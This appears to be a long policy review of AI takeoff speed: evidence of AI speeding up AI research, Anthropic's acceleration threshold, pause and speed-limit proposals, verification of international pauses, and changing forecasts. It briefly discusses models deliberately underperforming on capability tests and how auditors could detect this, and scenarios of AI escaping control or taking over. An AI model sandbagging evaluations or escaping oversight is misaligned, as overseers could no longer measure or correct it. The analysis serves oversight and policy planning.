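### OpenAI's pretraining record

A different kind of evidence comes from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that better prediction lies behind most advances in AI, so progress in prediction is the key thing to track.

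METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), covers 13 models that OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code. It fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the average probability that a new model gave to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

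There is an ordinary explanation for the sevenfold acceleration, even though it looks far more dramatic than METR's finding at Anthropic. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, then quickly trained larger models on computing power it already had. The last step is the kind of compute overhang Altman hoped to avoid.

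The delay could explain much of the drop in loss. In six months at the new rate, loss falls by 0.078, which would have taken three and a half years at the old rate. Two years of delayed progress at the old rate would account for a little over half of that. It might account for more, because the old rate includes the years when pretraining was stuck and so is probably lower than normal. Larger training runs could account for the rest without any help from AI researchers. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is definitely right. More data from 2027 would help test it, because progress that came from a backlog would slow once the backlog ran out.

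Loss also misses a large part of what makes models capable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Anyone tracking only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models and the acceleration that came with it.

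The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend but the Epoch Capabilities Index and one of METR's own indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that METR researchers suggested in December. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a long output, so a model may predict the next word much better without making equally good use of the thousands of words it writes while solving a problem.

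### Measurement is getting harder

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that AI capabilities are becoming harder to measure. One reason is that models are running out of benchmark tasks they can't do. When a model solves 98 of 100 tasks, the next one can gain at most two points, however much better it is. METR noted that the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index increasingly have this problem. Slower gains in scores could therefore mean that progress has slowed, or only that the tests have become too easy.

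Experiments on people have become harder too. METR's first study of experienced open-source developers, with data from early 2025, found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. A second study began in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted its results. Many developers refused to take part because the experiment required them to do some tasks without AI. The people who value AI most were therefore the most likely to be missing, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, so the researchers could not tell how long each task had taken.

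As a result, the easiest methods to use when labour uplift matters most are the least reliable ones, such as asking staff how much faster they feel. Internal records like those METR saw are better, but they are the evidence companies are most reluctant to publish.

### Will the acceleration compound?

A company that progresses at twice its old speed has not necessarily begun a software intelligence explosion, because the pace also has to keep rising. At a steady double speed, the company would make six years' worth of progress at the old pace in three years. If its speed doubled again each year, it would make 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. The two cases look the same after the first year, with two years' worth of progress in each, and METR's data on the faster period cover only about one year, which is too short to tell them apart.

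Cotra expects by default that better AI will speed up researchers further, and thinks a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The result also surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

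Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could come in 2027.

His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. He replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants a method that works. A system that tries thousands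 of combinations of known ideas could find many such methods. As an example, Patel cites a researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

One weakness of the comparison is that checking a finished proof takes little computation, whereas a company has to train a model with a new recipe to find out whether it works, and some recipes help only at large scale. AI might produce a thousand promising ideas a day at a company with enough chips to test ten. Patel's argument is strongest for improvements that show up in small, quick experiments.

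Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down, is at least as aggressive as Patel's forecast.

Others doubt that AI research will keep speeding itself up. The technologist Ramez Naam argued more than a decade ago that building a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. If so, returns to software research are below 1, and progress would eventually slow down. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself, though they thought it was getting stronger. Erdil, whose forecast was much lower than Kokotajlo's, is closer to this view.

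METR's finding is consistent with the sceptics' view, because returns below 1 still allow a large initial rise in speed, followed by a gradual slowdown. But it weakens a different sceptical claim, that bottlenecks such as chips would stop AI assistance from noticeably speeding up progress. If METR is right about the cause, AI assistance has already noticeably sped up progress at one company.

Even if the pace keeps rising, it may rise unevenly. METR warned that its result might apply only to well-specified tasks, and not to messy ones whose answers are hard to grade. In that case, an AI company could build an Automated Coder quickly but take much longer to develop the research judgement that a Superhuman AI Researcher needs.

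## How do safety thresholds and slowdown proposals use takeoff speed?

Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping people develop new biological and chemical weapons, and for the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists recent changes to both. A threshold based on speed can take effect whenever progress accelerates, so nobody has to forecast the date. Many proposals for slowing AI down share this advantage. Some would limit how fast AI can improve, and others would make companies wait before one model helps build the next.

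### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's name for the event is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the July 2026 version of the policy, the company crosses the threshold when it meets two conditions:

1. Its AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, or it expects them to.
2. The cause is plausibly that AI is automating research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

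By METR's best guess, AI alone had not quite doubled the pace at Anthropic. If the policy required proof of a doubling, Anthropic could reasonably argue that the company was still below the threshold. That argument is much weaker under the actual wording, "plausibly", because the company only has to find it plausible that AI alone doubled the pace.

People disagree about whether and when Anthropic crossed the threshold. In August the company put its speed-up below twofold, and in early November it stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That week, Cotra compared the policy with METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had done so by 15 July. That date is about three and a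 half months before the filing, a gap equal to about seven months of progress at the old pace if progress had doubled in speed.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning and fast progress can begin while models are still fairly safe. METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, from February. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

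Crossing the threshold may not require Anthropic to stop anything. The company once promised to pause whenever a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an anonymous critic's web page, reports that a new version of the policy dropped this promise in February. Under that version, Anthropic would pause only if its leaders decided both that the company was ahead in the race and that the danger was "material". Anthropic reasoned that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on. If the July version kept this arrangement, crossing the threshold gives a warning but does not by itself require a pause, and the warning helps only if somebody has already decided how to respond.

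Anthropic has since chosen to slow down slightly. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

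### Proposals for a slower takeoff

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not propose a particular speed. One signatory, Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

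In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined legislation that would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* recommends that governments consider a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. This would set a minimum length for every gap between milestones. If a gap would take four years at the old pace, a limit of twice that pace makes it last at least two years, and a limit of ten times that pace makes it last at least 4.8 months. GovAI also wants governments to be able to shut down high-stakes experiments, and to develop ways to verify international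 agreements before they need them.

Governments can't enforce a limit on the pace of AI progress if they don't know how fast it is. Chan and colleagues, whose paper underlies GovAI's advice, found that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. They suggest that companies report how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how spending is divided between people, experiments and AI labour. They also want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears.

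A draft US law, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. In one of the AI Futures Project's examples, AI advances from Automated Coder (AC) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in the same amount of time.

That example comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for the US government:

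- **A temporary pause.** Companies could, for instance, have to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies might have to spend 70% on customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish.
- **Older models for research.** Companies could use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1% a month.

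In August the AI Futures Project considered the risk limit the best option in principle but the hardest to carry out well. In its example, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of leading to irreversible AI takeover, and the limit reduces this to about 40%. By November the group was promoting a simpler rule, proposed by Larsen and Dean (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, that would cap the share of computing power companies spend on making AI more capable.

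The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July. In it, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI reach the level of top human experts in 2035, then pause until 2040.

The table shows which gaps these proposals would lengthen. The estimates for waiting periods come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. SAR stands for Superhuman AI Researcher.

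| Proposal | What would take longer | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Progress as AI automates AI research | No figure |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasts throughout takeoff | Reaching SAR, and going from SAR to TED-AI | SAR 2 weeks later, TED-AI 4 weeks later |
| Amodei's 60–90-day wait | The same | SAR 2 months later, TED-AI 3½ to 5 months later |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities, from January 2027 | Reaching and passing through an intelligence explosion | About a year |
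| Plan A | Going from TED-AI to superintelligence | At least 5 years |
| GovAI's speed limit | Every gap | Depends on the limit |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Every gap after the limit starts | Depends on the limit |

Amodei's wait would therefore add roughly 1.5 to 3 months between SAR and TED-AI. Even that estimate is generous, because Lifland assumed the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

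In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström made a cruder calculation of what Anthropic's own wait would achieve. He supposed that AI would escape the company's control after six more generations of models, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. The same calculation for Amodei's proposed law gives 12 to 18 months, far more than Lifland's estimate, mainly because Häggström assumed progress would stop during each wait. In practice, researchers could keep working with the previous model.

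For a similar reason, Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this figure was slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods.

Waiting periods have more effect when progress is fast. At the old pace, a nine-month-old model is nine months of progress behind the best one. If AI improves ten times as fast, the same model is behind by what used to be seven and a half years of progress. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development would therefore lose little by accepting a waiting period, because they expect it to hardly slow anything down.

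### What a three-month pause buys

A pause can have very different effects depending on when it happens. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, provides an economic model that makes this easy to see. Gan borrows the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff and measures capability, F, on a scale from 0 at the AC to 1 at TED-AI. The pace at which F rises is:

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the total computing power available, and x is the share spent on making AI more capable. φ(F) measures how productive research is when AI has reached capability F. Gan sets ε at one-half, so a company needs four times as much computing power to double the pace of research.

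Better AI makes research more productive, so φ rises tenfold during the takeoff. Computing power also doubles every six months, so it is eight times as large after 18 months, which raises the pace of progress about 2.8-fold. Together, these changes mean that AI is improving about 28 times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start.

The first half of the capability scale therefore takes about 15 months and the second half about three. The four quarters take roughly eleven months, four months, two months and one month. If a government waited until AI was halfway to TED-AI to start writing a rule, five-sixths of the time would already have passed.

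Now suppose a company stops all capability research for three months while its computing power continues to grow. The equation gives these results:

| Start of the pause | TED-AI arrives | Time from halfway to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 18 | 2.9 months |
| At the AC | Month 19.1 | 2.7 months |
| Halfway to TED-AI | Month 20.6 | 5.5 months |

The early pause delays TED-AI by only about five weeks, because the company returns to work with more computing power and has more than a year to make up the lost time. It also gets through the second half slightly faster than it would have without a pause. The late pause almost doubles the length of the second half, because the company has much less time left to catch up.

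A late pause isn't necessarily safer. Gan separates the danger of having a capable system from the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. A pause removes only the second, so a company that pauses halfway up the capability scale still has a fairly dangerous system. In Gan's baseline, three-quarters of the total danger falls in the second half of the scale. A year of safety research at the usual rate reduces the danger at every later level by about 64%.

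The AI Futures Project prefers to slow the later stages, partly because smarter AI could help with alignment and governance. Gan's baseline doesn't include this advantage, since it assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout. The decision about when to slow down therefore depends heavily on how much safety research benefits from smarter AI. Gan stresses that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

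The equation also helps explain why a cap on computing power causes a one-year delay. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% would immediately reduce the pace by about half in Gan's model. But if the company's total computing power doubled every six months, after about a year it would have as much for capabilities research as it did before the cap. To keep progress slow for longer, the government would have to keep lowering the cap or limit the supply of chips.

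### Why a long pause gets harder to verify

Growing computing power also makes an international pause less stable. In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer.

If both countries agree to pause, either could secretly continue, and the other would need time to detect this and restart its own programme. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After two years of growth in computing power, it would need less than six months, even though neither country's AI has improved.

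With less time to respond, each country has to monitor the other more closely. Gan calculates that once the follower could catch up in less than about seven months, adequate monitoring would cost more than a country gains from cooperating. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

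Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so it would need better terms than any of these. The plan does include strict checks. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited clusters. Limiting the growth of computing power would help too, because that growth shortens the response time in Gan's model.

More evenly matched countries have less room for error. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

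### If rivals keep going

Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The group also argues that racing achieves little if China can steal the models. A slower pace could increase the American lead if companies used the time to improve security.

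Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills that Amodei recommends for that purpose.

In Gan's model, if the follower keeps racing, a waiting period or a monthly risk limit makes the leader's own AI safer but increases the danger to the world. Both rules cause most of their delay late in the takeoff, when a follower that catches up will also have very capable AI. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly, so it has less of this drawback. A rule that works well under an international agreement may therefore be a poor choice for a country acting alone.

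Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. On that view, domestic rules are useful mainly because they give more time to negotiate with China.

### Who would check?

Companies have strong reasons to cheat, and some of the rules are hard to define. Auditors enforcing a waiting period would have to decide whether each use of a model counted as AI research. Enforcing a minimum share for safety would require them to separate safety research from work that makes AI more capable, and many projects do both.

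Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips, classify the jobs using AI and human review, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. They would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The AI Futures Project had earlier proposed making companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would then pay for it alone but share the benefits with its competitors.

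A speed limit also requires a reliable measure of speed. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, though the AI Futures Project expects auditors to be able to detect this, for example by giving a model extra training on research tasks and seeing how much it improves. Even when companies are honest, speed is much harder to measure than shares of computing power. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so widely that a company accused of breaking a limit of twice the old pace could easily dispute the result.

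### Lost benefits and self-interest

Slowing AI down would also delay medical and scientific advances. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter" that would be hard to recover from. It treats never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate existential risk.

This is a stronger objection to a long pause than to a waiting period of a few months. Some proposals would even increase the share of computing power used to serve customers, from 19% to 51% in Larsen and Dean's example. Companies would earn more from existing models, which might keep investors interested while progress slowed.

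A different objection is that companies could make AI much safer without slowing it down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking computing power for safety research from customers instead of from capabilities research. This leaves the arrival dates unchanged. In the baseline scenario, doing most of the safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. In a less dangerous scenario, it cuts the chance from 25% to 14%. The best rule tested that also slowed capabilities research reduced the chance by less than one additional percentage point. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, and a 51% chance of catastrophe is still very high. But it suggests that advocates of a slowdown should have to show what it would add to a large increase in safety research.

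Others would slow down only if specific dangers appear. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that AI research is moving towards full automation but are less sure how much this will speed up AI's capabilities. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, proposes "if-then" pacing, in which governments would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed one, governments would encourage them to move computing power and staff into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. This avoids slowing progress for no reason, but in a fast takeoff there may be very little time to act after a threshold is crossed.

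Some critics suspect that AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation of "regulatory capture". He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't think obeying a federal law should protect a company from lawsuits, which makes his plan less convenient for Anthropic. The AI Futures Project points out that officials could also use subjective risk assessments to punish a company they disliked, whereas a cap on computing power would apply equally to every frontier company.

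Some people also doubt that companies mean their calls for a slowdown. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that Anthropic called in June for a way for all the leading companies to slow down or pause together. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the call was genuine. Anthropic's later delays are some evidence that it was, though by Lifland's estimates they slowed the company very little.

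### Slow down or stop?

Lifland and Häggström both think Amodei's proposals are far too weak. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if nobody else does, and objects that Amodei won't adopt the 60–90-day wait without a guarantee that competitors will too.

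In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a version of a unilateral pause that answers part of the worry about rivals. One company would stop its frontier training, and perhaps smaller experiments, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would resume if the pause didn't lead others to stop. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, so it could begin without waiting for an agreement.

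Deciding when the attempt has failed is difficult. Irving notes that a company that promises a conditional pause has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies seldom do. A fast takeoff makes the decision harder, because rivals that keep going gain more during each month the company waits.

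## How can one plan when takeoff forecasts keep changing?

Following the same forecasters over time is one way to judge how far to trust takeoff forecasts. The AI Futures Project is a good case because largely the same people have made all its revisions, and they explain each one.

| Date | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with later median dates | |
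| December 2025 | Median for an Automated Coder (AC): late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or 2032 (Lifland) | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Median for an AC: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster progress in AI coding |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | New forecasting methods, which changed the dates only slightly |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

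In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but that it would probably arrive later. These views are compatible. For example, if 2027 has a 15% chance and no other year has more than 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will probably arrive in some other year.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model put full coding automation three to five years later than before. The group attributed most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding, and less of it to new evidence about AI. A Guardian article was headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that this article and others contained substantial errors.

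The April revision was based more on evidence. The AI Futures Project had thought that the length of coding tasks AI could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and decided that an AC would need to handle one-year tasks reliably rather than three-year tasks. On a simple extrapolation, that judgement alone brings the AC about six months closer.

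In April, the group's median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) moved about a year and a half earlier, roughly as far as its dates for the AC. The implied gap between the two hardly changed, so a planner who needed only the gap could have ignored the revision.

In December, both forecasters adjusted their forecasts for possible errors, and both adjustments now look unhelpful. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages. Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that an AC was no more than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model's later dates. Unknown errors can evidently make a forecast too late as well as too early.

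Lifland's full range has held up better than his median. He gave a 10% chance that an AC would arrive before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. Someone who planned for that whole range would have made some preparations for an arrival in 2027.

### The November forecast

Kokotajlo's August forecast was the group's most aggressive, but it gave less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's report. That speed-up is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group now expects an SAR in 2027 and puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

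They relied partly on several simple calculations:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
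| Use Davidson's toy model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |

The first three methods don't account for further acceleration as AI takes over more research, so their dates could be too late. But most of the methods depend on the same recent burst of progress, so if that burst was temporary, or METR overestimated it, several of the dates will be too early.

An error in how fast AI's speed-up is growing can change a forecast more than an error in its current size. Suppose staff think AI makes them 12 times as fast, but the true figure is 6. If the speed-up doubles every six months, correcting the mistake delays the forecast by only six months. But if the speed-up actually doubles once a year instead of every six months, all the remaining progress takes twice as long as forecast.

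Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error in the model's parameters and structure, but reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the new modelling might also contain mistakes. They can correct a single wrong parameter, but if the model leaves out something important, its next forecast could be just as far off, in either direction.

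A single surprise should reduce confidence in a model but doesn't refute it, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. Suppose someone thought in August that the model had an 80% chance of being roughly right, and gave the other 20% to a rival model in which such a large speed-up was 40% likely. If the speed-up is real, they should now give the rival model a 71% chance of being right.

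Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people have changed their forecasts too much. METR's report contains no evidence about how soon an SAR would become equally good at medicine or law, where data may be much harder to collect. The group could therefore be right about an SAR in 2027 and still predict TED-AI years too early.

Tadepalli also thinks AI may have caused less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR estimated. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model Tadepalli cites, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI.

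Tadepalli's other argument is about labour uplift. He calculates that if AI really made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

OpenAI's survey question compared its latest AI with the older GPT-5.2, so the figure of 1.3 leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. But for the total to reach seven, GPT-5.2 alone would have had to make researchers more than five times as fast. The survey is therefore a good reason to doubt the largest estimates of uplift, though conditions at Anthropic may be different.

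### From 2028 to 2049

A forecast can also change even when nothing in the world has. While building a simpler model at METR, Kwa found that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model could move its forecast for the AC from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determines whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can handle is easier than the last.

Suppose AI is eight doublings away from a milestone, and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, AI reaches the milestone in 32 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 23 months, and if each takes 10% more, it takes 46. As with doublings of software efficiency, the three cases look almost the same at first, so recent data can't show which one is right.

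METR (2026) sees a good argument that the trend will eventually speed up, because an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on the length of tasks it could complete. But there is little data on how sharp the speedup will be. It is also unclear what a three-year task means for an AI. METR's test tasks are self-contained, whereas people usually work with others on projects that last months.

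The two methods the AI Futures Project added in August made its forecasts less dependent on this parameter. Kwa believes any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. He would have liked to test his own model against earlier years, but that probably isn't feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025.

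### How much weight a forecast can bear

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field of AGI forecasting and found similar problems throughout. No one can yet score a forecast of AGI's arrival, because AGI hasn't arrived. They cite a study of 95 earlier predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Small teams build the influential models, and outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors.

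They rated growth in computing power, investment, and the general shift towards earlier forecasts as the most robust signals. They gave their lowest rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact. They recommend independent checks of the main models and forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which would soon show who forecasts well.

They also suggest that it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. This is hard to accept, because three years is long enough to pass a law, staff an agency or complete several rounds of safety research.

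People have begun to score short-range forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly everyone expected slower progress over 18 months than occurred. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of forecasting geopolitics, were among the furthest off. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that mid-January 2026 forecasts about software engineering already felt much too conservative a month later.

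Moving every date earlier in response would be risky. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses results in which forecasters overestimated progress, though it suggests that they shouldn't change their views much as a group. Even an accurate benchmark forecast is of little use for predicting takeoff if high scores don't translate into useful research.

### Forecasts that assume full speed

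The AI Futures Project's latest dates are based on the assumption that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so they are not predictions of what will happen. If TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 at full speed, but there is a 30% chance that governments or companies slow down enough to prevent this, the overall chance is 35%.

If the AI industry pauses, as Lifland and colleagues want, and TED-AI doesn't arrive in 2027, that won't show that their forecast was wrong. Forecasts can also speed up the development they predict by attracting money and talent. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation and became a target that the chip industry planned around.

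A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs the full-speed forecast, because it shows what could happen if the government does nothing. A ministry drawing up its 2028 budget needs a forecast that accounts for the chance of a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues would like forecasters to estimate how dates change under different policies, which would help with both decisions.

### A three-year project

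In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from an AC to superintelligence (ASI) within one year and a 60% chance within three. By those odds, a three-year project that starts when the AC arrives has a 40% chance of finishing before ASI.

An earlier start improves the odds. The project finishes in time if:

lead + gap > duration

The lead is how long before the AC the project starts, and the gap is the time from AC to ASI.

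| Project starts | Work left when the AC arrives | Chance of finishing before ASI |
|---|---|---|
| When the AC arrives | 3 years | 40% |
| 1 year earlier | 2 years | About 55% |
| 2 years earlier | 1 year | 70% |
| 3 years earlier | None | Almost certain |

(The 55% assumes that ASI is equally likely to arrive in the second year and the third.)

The third year of lead is worth twice as much as either of the first two, because stopping at two years would leave the project exposed to the 30% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year.

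But starting two years before the AC requires knowing roughly when the AC will arrive, so a planner with exactly the right odds for the gap could still fail by getting the date wrong. A planner who used Lifland's December median of mid-2032 would have scheduled the start for mid-2030. By April, Lifland's median for the AC had moved to mid-2030, which left no lead and a 40% chance of success. If an SAR arrives in 2027, the project would start about three years after AI has taken over AI research.

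Starting immediately would have been safer. If the project had begun in January 2026 and the AC arrived in July 2027, it would have 18 months of work left and a little over a 60% chance of finishing in time.

Some projects can't start early. Researchers can't run safety tests on an AC until it exists, so their chance of finishing in time depends only on the gap. Other work might go faster once AI coders can help, which would improve all the odds in the table.

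### Choosing a plan

A physicist who writes as titotal criticised the *AI 2027* model and recommended "plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty" instead. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters reply that they never told people to trust the model completely and that they use other evidence themselves. Titotal's advice is sensible, but following it still requires some forecast, because nobody can tell whether a plan would survive a fast takeoff without deciding how fast a takeoff could plausibly be.

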